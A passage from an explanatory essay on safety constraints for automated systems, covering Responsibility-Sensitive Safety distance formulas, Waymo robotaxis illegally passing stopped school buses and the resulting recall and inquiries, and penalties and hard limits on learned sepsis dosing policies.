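The formula reduces the state of the road and the car to a few numbers. Koopman and colleagues examine what happens when those numbers are wrong. Intel funded their work and employed one co-author, Weast. Braking depends on friction, which varies with the tyres and the surface. On a descent, gravity works against the brakes, and in a bend the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car. If a slope reduces each car's braking by 1 m/s² in the worked example, the minimum gap rises from 42 m to 50 m.

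The danger is greater when only the rear car loses braking power. Suppose it keeps a gap of 42 m because its software is set for braking of 6 m/s², but worn or wet brakes deliver only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the stationary car ahead at about 18 m/s (65 km/h). In a similar example from Koopman and colleagues, the front car brakes on a cleared track through snow while the rear car, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. The rear car also cannot directly measure how hard the front car can brake, which better tyres or upgraded brakes may have increased.

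Sensor errors have the same effect as wrong parameters. If the front car is travelling at 27 m/s but the sensors report 30, the true minimum in the example is about 52 m, but the checker accepts 42 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to control such errors by having at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then be enough to validate a rate of one fatality per billion hours. That depends on the systems failing independently, but bad weather can impair several sensors at once. Koopman and colleagues add that a run of wildly inaccurate readings is always possible, and that a moving car may not have time to take enough extra measurements to make the probability negligible. Popov, Strigini and colleagues, three of whom are at Intel, state in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) that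 no existing safety concept guarantees freedom from accidents.

Setting every parameter to its worst value is impractical, as a selection of results from Koopman and colleagues shows. They calculated the minimum gap between two cars at 25 m/s under different braking limits, given in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 m/s²).

| Front car's hardest braking | Rear car's weakest braking: 0.05–0.1 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.6–1.0 g |
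|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 m | 68.2 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
| Above 1 g | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

Leaving a 700 m gap on a dry road in case of ice would be impractical. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the car's operating conditions into small regions, such as flat dry road or an icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. The car uses maps, weather data and its own measurements to determine which region it is in. It can also switch to a more cautious region before it has direct evidence of danger. For example, if a ball rolls into the street, a child is more likely to appear, so the car slows down before detecting one.

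This approach makes ordinary driving possible, but the guarantee depends on choosing the right region. If a car selects the region for dry road but meets ice, the gap it needs can jump from 40.5 m to 695.3 m. Koopman and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain, and leave the full mathematics of switching between regions to later work. Even the worst value in the table would not cover every case. The researchers describe a front car that slides down into an icy valley, up the other side and back again, and hits a follower that had left a very large gap.

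### Assigning blame

The rules that control a car can also be used to assign responsibility after a crash, since a road user is responsible if they did not perform the proper response. Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s, with b_min = 6 m/s², when the gap falls below 42 m. If its log shows that it braked at only 2 m/s² after the response time, it is responsible. If it braked at 6 m/s² and still hit the front car because that car braked at 9 m/s², the front car is responsible for exceeding b_max.

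This is a rule trace, and it gives an investigator specific facts to check, such as the gap, the speeds, the time the danger began and the braking that followed. But whether a driver complied depends on the chosen parameters. A driver who keeps 50 m at 30 m/s complies if b_min is 6, but should already be braking if b_min is 4.

Under the model, a car can seriously harm someone without being responsible. For example, it is not responsible for injuring a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against a red light when the car is too close to stop. In some crashes, nobody involved is to blame. If a driver swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, the driver behind may hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not blame the second driver, who could reasonably expect the first to keep a safe distance. The first driver broke the rules but was not in the collision.

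In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used RSS to sort simulated crashes by responsibility. They started from traffic scenes in nuScenes, a dataset of recorded urban driving, and trained a simulated road user to cause collisions with a learned planner. They attributed a crash to the planner if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it in the same situation. They used three models of that driver: the fuzzy safety model from United Nations regulation R157, a Japanese model, and RSS.

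Under RSS, the planner was at fault in 97.1% of the crashes, compared with 88.7% under the fuzzy model and 79.7% under the Japanese one. Under all three, the planner should have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and no careful driver could have avoided 2.2%. For the other 24%, the result depended on the model. The models differ mainly in how quickly and how hard a careful driver is assumed to brake. The high percentages are weak evidence of how often self-driving cars are at fault, because Xiao and colleagues designed the simulated road user to cause avoidable crashes. Crashes were also harder to attribute at roundabouts, where braking alone resolves fewer conflicts. On recordings from German roundabouts, the planner was at fault in only 57.5% of crashes under the fuzzy model.

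### From avoiding collisions to completing a manoeuvre

A car can obey the original RSS rules and still fail to get where it needs to go. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the example of a car that must pull over and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. Keeping safe distances prevents a crash, but the car may stay boxed in by other traffic until it has passed the place. Goal-aware RSS also requires a proof that the car reaches its destination. It splits the manoeuvre into lane changes and a final stop, then works backwards. The conditions for stopping at the right place determine where the car must be, and how fast it may be going, when it reaches the shoulder. Those requirements then determine the conditions for the preceding lane change.

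*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains the logic behind these proofs. Each has the form {P} α {Q} : S, meaning that if condition P holds when the car begins response α, the response will finish with goal Q achieved, and safety condition S will hold throughout. The method still needs a separate rule for each driving scenario, although proofs for the parts of a manoeuvre can be combined. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies it to intersections.

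*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects instead that the original model expresses its rules as equations of motion, so nobody can use formal logic to work out what the rules imply when combined. It therefore restates them in deontic logic, which represents obligations and permissions. Under the restated rules, a car must avoid aggressive driving and may drive assertively.

### Standards and use on the road

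A shared standard for the parameters would settle many of these disputes. IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions that safety models for automated vehicles make about other road users. Popov and colleagues cite its minimum braking value of 2 m/s², which they use to decide when human drivers in recorded traffic were braking for a hazard. Using this value as b_min in the worked example would require a gap of about 207 m, or almost seven seconds. A value that suits one purpose can be unusable for another, so a standard needs to specify which road user and situation each value describes. Mobileye also lists a Chinese industry standard that uses RSS to define minimum distances, dangerous situations and proper responses.

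Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye were using the model in their test fleet of fully automated vehicles. Mobileye has adapted it for cars with human drivers. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes a system that brakes preventively, with the same guarantee that no collisions occur if everyone complies. By 2026 the model was also running on the research car used by Dehler and colleagues at Ulm University.

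Mobileye says on its page that its automated vehicles brake as soon as the gap falls below the minimum, but the page is old enough to list IEEE 2846 as forthcoming, so it is weak evidence of what the company's cars do now. The page gives the rules, formulas and standards but no figures for crashes or for how often the checker intervenes. If Mobileye published those figures with its parameter values, readers could see how much the checker contributes to safety in real traffic and how often it slows the car unnecessarily.

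## Waymo robotaxis and the stopped school bus

The school-bus rule leaves little room for dispute, unlike the safe-distance formula, whose parameters engineers can contest. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and from 2025 its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had their signals on. In the best-documented cases, the car stopped first and then drove on before the signals ended.

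### From the first report to the recall

The official inquiries began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of it from the media. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

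The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its buses' stop-arm cameras. Its bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. The district's lawyers wrote in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that one car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road.

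Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. These five are weaker evidence against the updates than they seem. Waymo installed the new software gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old version. The gradual installation does not explain an incident on 1 December. According to a complaint quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*, the bus's lights had been flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed.

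On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December. On 10 December it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which manufacturers describe a defect and its remedy. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo's software has features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do, and deployed it broadly in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus's signals were still on, a problem the features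 had not caused before. The remedy was a software release in which clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped. That release also made other changes to behaviour around school buses, which the filing does not specify.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The Austin violations began in the first week of classes in August, before most of the fleet had the faulty release, so some may have had a different cause.

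### Two rules and an order of priority

A method called rulebooks can separate the two errors in this account. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Waymo has not published how its software represents rules, so the example below models the explanation in its filing and not its code.

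In a rulebook, a rule is a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0 for how badly it violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. For a speed limit, the number can be the seconds the car spends above it, and for a rule against hitting people, it can be the kinetic energy that reaches their bodies. Censi and colleagues grade violations because a car sometimes has only bad options and must still pick the least bad one.

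The rulebook also ranks the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. When all the rules are ranked in a single order, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Designers can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. Some outcomes then can't be ranked against each other, and the planner may choose either.

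The bus case needs two rules. Let B be the number of seconds the car spends moving past a school bus whose signals are on, and P the number of seconds it spends blocking a priority vehicle. The car can wait or go. The figures are invented.

| What the software estimates | Waiting | Going | Choice if P ranks first | Choice if B ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals on, car blocks nobody | B = 0, P = 0 | B = 5, P = 0 | Wait | Wait |
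| Signals on, car blocks the bus | B = 0, P = 20 | B = 5, P = 0 | Go | Wait |
| Signals off, car blocks nobody | B = 0, P = 0 | B = 0, P = 0 | Tie | Tie |

If the first row is true, the car waits under either order, so a bad order can remain in the software without causing trouble. But if a wrong prediction makes the planner use the second row and P ranks first, waiting looks worse than going and the car passes the bus. This is illegal, even though both rules are sensible and the planner applied them correctly to the facts it was given.

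In this model, the violation requires two errors. The wrong prediction is an error in the estimated state, and the wrong order of the rules is an error in the specification, which fails to match what its designers wanted. Waymo's remedy corrects the order, which should keep the car still even when it wrongly predicts that it is in the way. Under this model, testing could miss the fault because the order of two rules has no effect until they conflict, and before the August release they may hardly ever have conflicted at a school bus.

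Many planners add up weighted violations instead of ranking the rules. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats this as the special case where all rules have equal rank. With equal weights, the totals in the second row are 20 for waiting and 5 for going, so the car goes. Counting each second of B ten times raises the total for going to 50, and the car then waits unless it predicts a blockage of more than 50 seconds. If B has strict priority, the car waits however long the predicted blockage is.

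Censi and colleagues tested how priorities affected their own planner. They fed it false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead. Their car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down before hitting the vehicle there. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

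No single order suits every scene. If an ambulance really is stuck behind a car that is waiting for a school bus, the second row of the table is true, and the corrected order leaves the ambulance stuck. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, lets priorities change with the scenario. For example, an ambulance on duty may rank its own progress above the rules on road layout and drive against the traffic. The benchmark also includes an algorithm that swaps the priorities of rule groups until the rulebook agrees better with people's judgements of sample trajectories. This algorithm is a doubtful way to rank a legal duty, because people's judgements do not change the law.

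Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, following an informed debate, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, not engineers. Their production software had about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs that could conflict. Sorting the rules into a dozen ranked groups, as the paper proposes, leaves 66 pairs of groups to put in order.

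### A question to a remote worker

Reordering the rules cannot fix the case in the third row of the table. If the software classifies the bus's signals as off, neither rule prevents the car from going, so it follows a lower-priority rule about making progress and drives on. Something similar happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo had installed the remedy.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus was picking up students on a road with two through-lanes in each direction. It had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed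 the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. While the car waited, another driver passed in the lane to its right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The driver behind followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

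This was a hand-off, but the worker was asked for a fact about the bus, not a decision about driving. The car had stopped in time and sent the right question. The worker's answer then set the signals to "off" in the car's estimated state, so the bus rule no longer applied. Any system that uses people as its fallback has the same weakness, including medical software that refers doubtful answers to a clinician. The record of the exchange still serves as a rule trace, because investigators can use it to locate the error in a single answer. The district's videos could show only that a car had passed a bus. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered "No" or determined the probable cause.

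NHTSA had raised the issue six weeks earlier, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December. It asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria the software or a remote worker uses to decide that a car may proceed. For each incident, it also asked for an explanation of the software's decision and a video showing the car's planned path alongside the movements the software had predicted for other road users. Such a video would show a wrong prediction like the one behind the recall.

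One alternative is to keep some doubt after the answer. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, points out that the original rulebooks can judge an outcome only once it is complete, whereas a planner has to choose before it knows what others will do. The extended version replaces each rule r with

r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0)

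Here τ is the path the car is considering, r_τ is the uncertain violation that would result, ρ is a risk measure that turns this uncertainty into one number, and γ is the amount of risk the designers tolerate.

Suppose that after the "No" the software still assigns a 10% probability to the signals being on. If they are on, going would break the bus rule for 5 seconds. The average violation is then 0.5 seconds. The value at risk, a common measure that here means the level the violation stays within 90% of the time, is zero. The average over the worst 10% of cases is 5 seconds, and so is the worst case. If the designers tolerate a violation of 1 second, the car can go under the first two measures but has to wait under the other two. The specification should therefore state the risk measure as well as the rule.

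Wongpiromsarn also accounts for how the car's path affects other people's behavior. For instance, a pedestrian is more likely to step out when a car slows down near a crosswalk. A child may likewise take a car stopped beside a school bus as a sign that it is safe to cross. If so, setting off again would be more dangerous than never having stopped.

Austin's school district asked for a much cruder constraint, that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance. This rule would not have required the cars to recognise a bus or its signals, but it would have closed the service for more than eight hours a day. Waymo "refused to cease operations", a district spokesperson told Community Impact (*Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). The company did accept a restriction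 of this type in another case. According to a later recall report published by NHTSA (2026), it limited freeway driving because of problems around construction zones, and began to lift the limit on 25 June 2026 after updating the software.

Waymo also tested its cars around school buses. A document in the records of the Oregon Legislature quotes an official who lent the company seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. He said two or three more violations followed.

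### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy in November 2025, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The query was still new in mid-November, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

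Most incidents came after the remedy, which shows that the behaviour continued but is little evidence of how often it occurred. The faulty release was in use for three months at most before the remedy was complete, and the query opened almost a year later. If there had been 20 incidents before that date and 30 after it (invented numbers), 60% would have come after the remedy even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than half. NHTSA has not published the real count. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an anonymous article and so a weak source, reports that the agency's filing marks the totals as confidential.

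The remedy may also have fixed the fault Waymo described but left other causes in place. On 12 January, a remote worker gave a wrong answer, which had nothing to do with the priority between the two rules. If several of the later incidents had the same kind of cause, a new software update to the priorities would not prevent more like them.

Waymo's reply and NHTSA's statement could both be true, since the later incidents could have clustered between November and March. The reply is also weaker than a claim of no violations, because a car in Austin is cited only if a bus camera records it and the city mails a notice to its owner. The months since March also include the summer holidays. NHTSA's information request defined violations more broadly, counting a car that passed a bus just as the stop arm began to extend.

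### Is Waymo better than human drivers?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in January 2026 that the company had a better safety record around school buses than human drivers. In a statement to CBS News, reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he cited thousands of encounters a week across the United States, no collisions in the incidents under investigation, and more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin before the district began to reduce them. The claim has some basis, since five of the six drivers who passed the bus on 12 January were human.

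To compare Waymo with human drivers, however, we need the share of encounters with stopped school buses that ended in an illegal pass, and the number of encounters in Austin isn't available for either group. If human drivers there met stopped buses a million times a year, 10,000 violations would be 1% of encounters. With ten million encounters, it would be 0.1%. Waymo's 1.5 violations a week would be 1.5% if its Austin cars met 100 stopped buses a week, and 0.15% if they met 1,000. With these hypothetical totals, Waymo's violation rate could be anywhere from about one-seventh of the human rate to 15 times the human rate.

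Miles driven don't show how often a robotaxi encounters a stopped school bus, because a taxi that works mostly at night covers many miles without meeting one. Stop-arm cameras don't show this either, because they capture the vehicles that fail to stop. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, but has not published an answer. Before it decided on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall filing does not include those rates.

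Four sets of figures would allow a fair judgement:

- Waymo's encounters with stopped buses in Austin, before and after 17 November 2025.
- Human drivers' encounters on the same roads at the same hours.
- The total number of Waymo incidents, sorted by software version and cause.
- The number of times remote workers answered a question about a school bus, and how often they were wrong.

Human drivers' errors are mostly independent, whereas a single Waymo software release put the same fault into 3,067 cars within weeks. This difference would remain even if Waymo's cars were safer on average than human drivers. Fixes can also spread quickly, and Waymo updated every car in less than two weeks.

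### Waymo's onboard validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a component that looks much like a checker. In Waymo's account, a large neural network combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates paths for the car. A separate validation layer on board then verifies those paths. The network also produces explicit descriptions of objects and their attributes, which make such checks possible. A rule about school buses would need such an attribute for the state of the bus's signals.

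Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* gave more detail in August 2026. The layer checks every proposed path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that systems without such safeguards, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, could not meet the company's safety standard. Rivals such as Tesla and Wayve are developing such systems, so Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument.

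Waymo calls the layer itself "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques. A layer that tests every path can enforce its decisions without exception, but if a trained network makes those decisions, the guarantee is only as reliable as that network. Calculating stopping distance leaves little room for error, but determining whether a bus's signals are on depends on perception, where a trained network can be wrong.

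Neither post lists the traffic laws that the layer enforces, reports how many paths it blocks, or mentions school buses. It is therefore unknown whether the layer contains the bus rule now or did in the autumn of 2025.

Waymo describes the layer as independent, but according to the December post, the component that predicts other road users and generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. One misreading of a scene could therefore affect both the proposed path and its validation. A checker that contained the bus rule would have stopped the car on 12 January only if it had independently detected the bus's signals and given that detection priority over the remote worker's "No".

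## Dose limits on learned treatment for sepsis and diabetes

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors have no dosing rule for it as clear as the school-bus law, so researchers have trained systems to work out doses from the records of past patients, and have added penalties in training to discourage doses that doctors consider dangerous. Automatic insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes instead apply their limits in the device, each time they give a dose.

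### Learning doses from hospital records

Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure until the organs no longer receive enough blood. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that doctors traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. They first give fluid through a vein, and if that is not enough, they add a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Patients who need a vasopressor are in septic shock, and more than 40% of them die in hospital. Too much or too little of either treatment can harm a patient, and specialists still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

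Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the series of actions that earns the most reward. Its *policy* assigns an action to each state. In intensive care, the state is a summary of the patient's condition, the action is a dose, and the reward depends on whether the patient survives. A program can learn a game by trying moves and seeing what happens, but nobody can let it experiment on patients, so it has to learn from the doses that doctors gave in the past.

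A common method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for giving dose a in state s. It goes through the records step by step and moves each estimate closer to

r + γ · (the highest Q value in the next state)

Here r is the reward for the step, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. After many updates, a death at the end of a stay lowers the values of the doses given before it. The policy then recommends the dose with the highest value.

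Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, the starting point for much of this research, in 2018. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on 17,083 adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care records from Boston between 2001 and 2012. They split each patient's record into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. For each state, the system recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with five levels of each. Its policy is therefore a table with 750 rows, not a neural network, and a doctor could in principle read all of it. However, patients in the same state get the same recommendation, however much they differ.

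According to *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Raghu and colleagues used a neural network instead. Their network estimates a value for each of 25 similar actions from the patient's measurements. It can distinguish two patients whom the table would group together, but people can't read it row by row as they can the table.

### A penalty on sudden changes in dose

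Norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change in dose affects the patient almost immediately. A sudden large increase can raise blood pressure dangerously or disturb the heart's rhythm, and sudden withdrawal can make blood pressure collapse, so doctors usually change the dose gradually. The learned systems' reward depended on survival and signs of organ failure, not on the size of dose changes.

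In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) trained an adapted version of Raghu's network and looked for sudden changes in its recommendations for 2,160 patients who were not in its training data. The five vasopressor levels had typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and doctors usually consider anything above 0.5 high. The researchers counted the patients for whom the dose jumped between zero and the highest level in a single step.

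They then made two changes and retrained the network. They gave it the change from the previous dose as an extra input, and they added a penalty to the training loss:

λ · max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

| | Doctors | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump between zero and the highest level | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of the time with a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
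| Estimated reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The penalty removed more than three quarters of the jumps. But it was a soft constraint, and the retrained network still recommended the largest jump for 170 patients, about three times as many as the doctors did.

The threshold of 0.75 also lets some large changes go unpenalized. A jump from zero to the highest level measures 0.786 and incurs a penalty, but a jump from the second level to the highest measures 0.746 and does not. The researchers' count also misses this second jump, so a network could score perfectly and still recommend changes 95% as large as the penalized one. Jia and colleagues also plotted the largest change for each patient and found that the recommendations had become much smoother overall, so this network does not seem to recommend many changes just below the threshold.

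*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, sets out a plan for using the same network in hospitals. Its main safety requirement is that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". The retrained network recommends sudden changes for 8% of patients, compared with 3% for doctors, and the researchers judge that this meets the requirement. Since the requirement gives no number for "close", another reviewer could reject the network on the same figures.

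In this plan, the doctor writes down a dose, sees the network's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. This lets researchers measure how much the recommendation changes the doctor's mind, including any automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The plan also lists causes other than the network for a sudden change in dose, such as a kink in the infusion line. An alarm on the pump guards against a kink, which retraining the network would not do.

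### Four hazards chosen by doctors

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician itself against a wider set of rules in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They worked with expert clinicians to define four hazards, which cover giving too little or too much of each drug. They searched 984,269 decision points in the MIMIC-III records for situations where each hazard could arise, and counted how often the doctors had made the hazardous choice. Two of the hazards involve central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

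| Situation | Hazardous decision | Decision points in this situation | How often doctors took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low arterial and central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

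Doctors made at least one hazardous decision at 21,489 decision points (2.2% of the total). The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 (2.0%). It did better than the doctors on three of the hazards, but the difference on the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for every hazardous decision, which they chose by trial and error. The retrained version recommended a hazardous decision at 18,929 decision points (1.9%).

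That is 12% fewer than the doctors. However, the original system had already achieved half of this improvement without the penalty, and retraining removed only 1,150 of its 20,079 hazardous recommendations, or about one in 17.

A checker could have blocked all 18,929 of the rest, because each hazard depends only on recorded values and the proposed dose. But some of these decisions were probably right. Festor and colleagues note that doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high in patients with bleeding around the brain. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but the data probably still included some people at the end of life whose doctors had chosen not to treat their low blood pressure. Doctors also have no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure, so the researchers repeated their comparison over a range of thresholds.

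To learn when doctors made these decisions, the researchers trained another model to predict them and used SHAP, the post-hoc method described earlier, to rank the patients' characteristics. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with little organ failure, low lactate (a sign of adequate blood supply) and no sedation. They may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. A hard constraint would have required treatment for these patients.

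The table of states may also explain why the penalty had so little effect. If the retrained system kept the original 750 groups, a patient with a pressure of 53 and a patient with a pressure of 57 could fall in the same group. The system would then have to recommend the same dose for both, although giving no treatment is a hazard only for the first.

### Limits on the average and limits on every dose

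Both sepsis teams changed what the system tried to maximise and then counted the violations that remained. A constrained decision process states the limit separately. The system looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The first sum is the total reward over a patient's stay. The second is the total cost, where c could be 1 for each hazardous dose and 0 for any other. E is the expected value, the average over patients and the chance events of their illness. The limit d is the highest expected cost the designers accept.

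With a penalty, training maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the designers learn only afterwards how much cost a given λ leaves. With a constrained process, they choose the cost limit d, and the training procedure adjusts λ until the policy meets it. Festor and colleagues fixed their penalty at 30 points without setting any d, so the 1.9% was an outcome they had not set as a target.

Suppose that d is 0.1 hazardous doses per patient and that γ is 1. A policy that gives one hazardous dose to each of ten patients in a hundred meets the limit. So does a policy that gives ten hazardous doses to one patient and none to the other ninety-nine. A cap on every dose works differently:

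aₜ is in C(s′ₜ) at every step t

This rules out both policies if the estimated state s′ₜ is right. The two kinds of limit are equivalent only when costs are never negative and d is zero, because the average cost can then be zero only if no dose is hazardous. Even then, designers who work from records can only estimate the expected cost. An estimate of zero means that no hazard appeared in the data, which is a weaker guarantee than a checker that blocks hazardous doses.

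Under a cap on single doses, ten doses can each stay below the maximum and still add up to too much. A constrained process can instead apply its constraint to the total for the whole stay. A cap can account for that total only if the estimated patient state it uses includes the doses already given.

Since 2025, research on sepsis has combined a cost limit with a second constraint that keeps the policy close to treatments that are well represented in the records. Without the second constraint, a learned policy can favour a dose that doctors almost never gave, so the records contain little evidence of its effects. The mathematical guarantees apply to average results under stated assumptions, and the reported gains in survival are estimates from the same kind of records.

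### Why records cannot show a benefit to patients

Every learned policy described here has a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. Festor and colleagues put the value of the original AI Clinician at 99.5, the retrained version at 90 and the doctors at 0. These figures come from off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. They also depend directly on the reward. The retrained version's score includes the new penalties, so part of its lower value comes from the change in scoring rather than from worse treatment.

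Jia and colleagues fitted a model of how patients respond to treatment and used it to estimate each policy's reward. Penalising sudden jumps in dose removed three quarters of the network's estimated advantage over doctors, which fell from 3.74 points to 0.91. Some of the jumps may really have helped patients, or the fitted model may have overestimated the benefit of large doses, which are rare in the records. A model fitted to a handful of such cases can make absurd predictions, for example that a patient will leave intensive care within four hours of a very large vasopressor dose. It is impossible to determine from the records which explanation is right.

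Raghu's team and Jia's also plotted mortality against the difference between the policy's dose and the doctor's as evidence for their policies. Mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed, and Jia's team took this as a sign that the policy was effective. An invented example shows how a useless policy can produce the same pattern. A thousand patients with mild sepsis receive a low dose, and 10% die. Another thousand, severely ill, receive a high dose, and 40% die. A policy that recommends the low dose for everyone agrees with the doctors about the first group and disagrees about the second. Mortality is lower where they agree, even if the low dose would have killed many of the severely ill.

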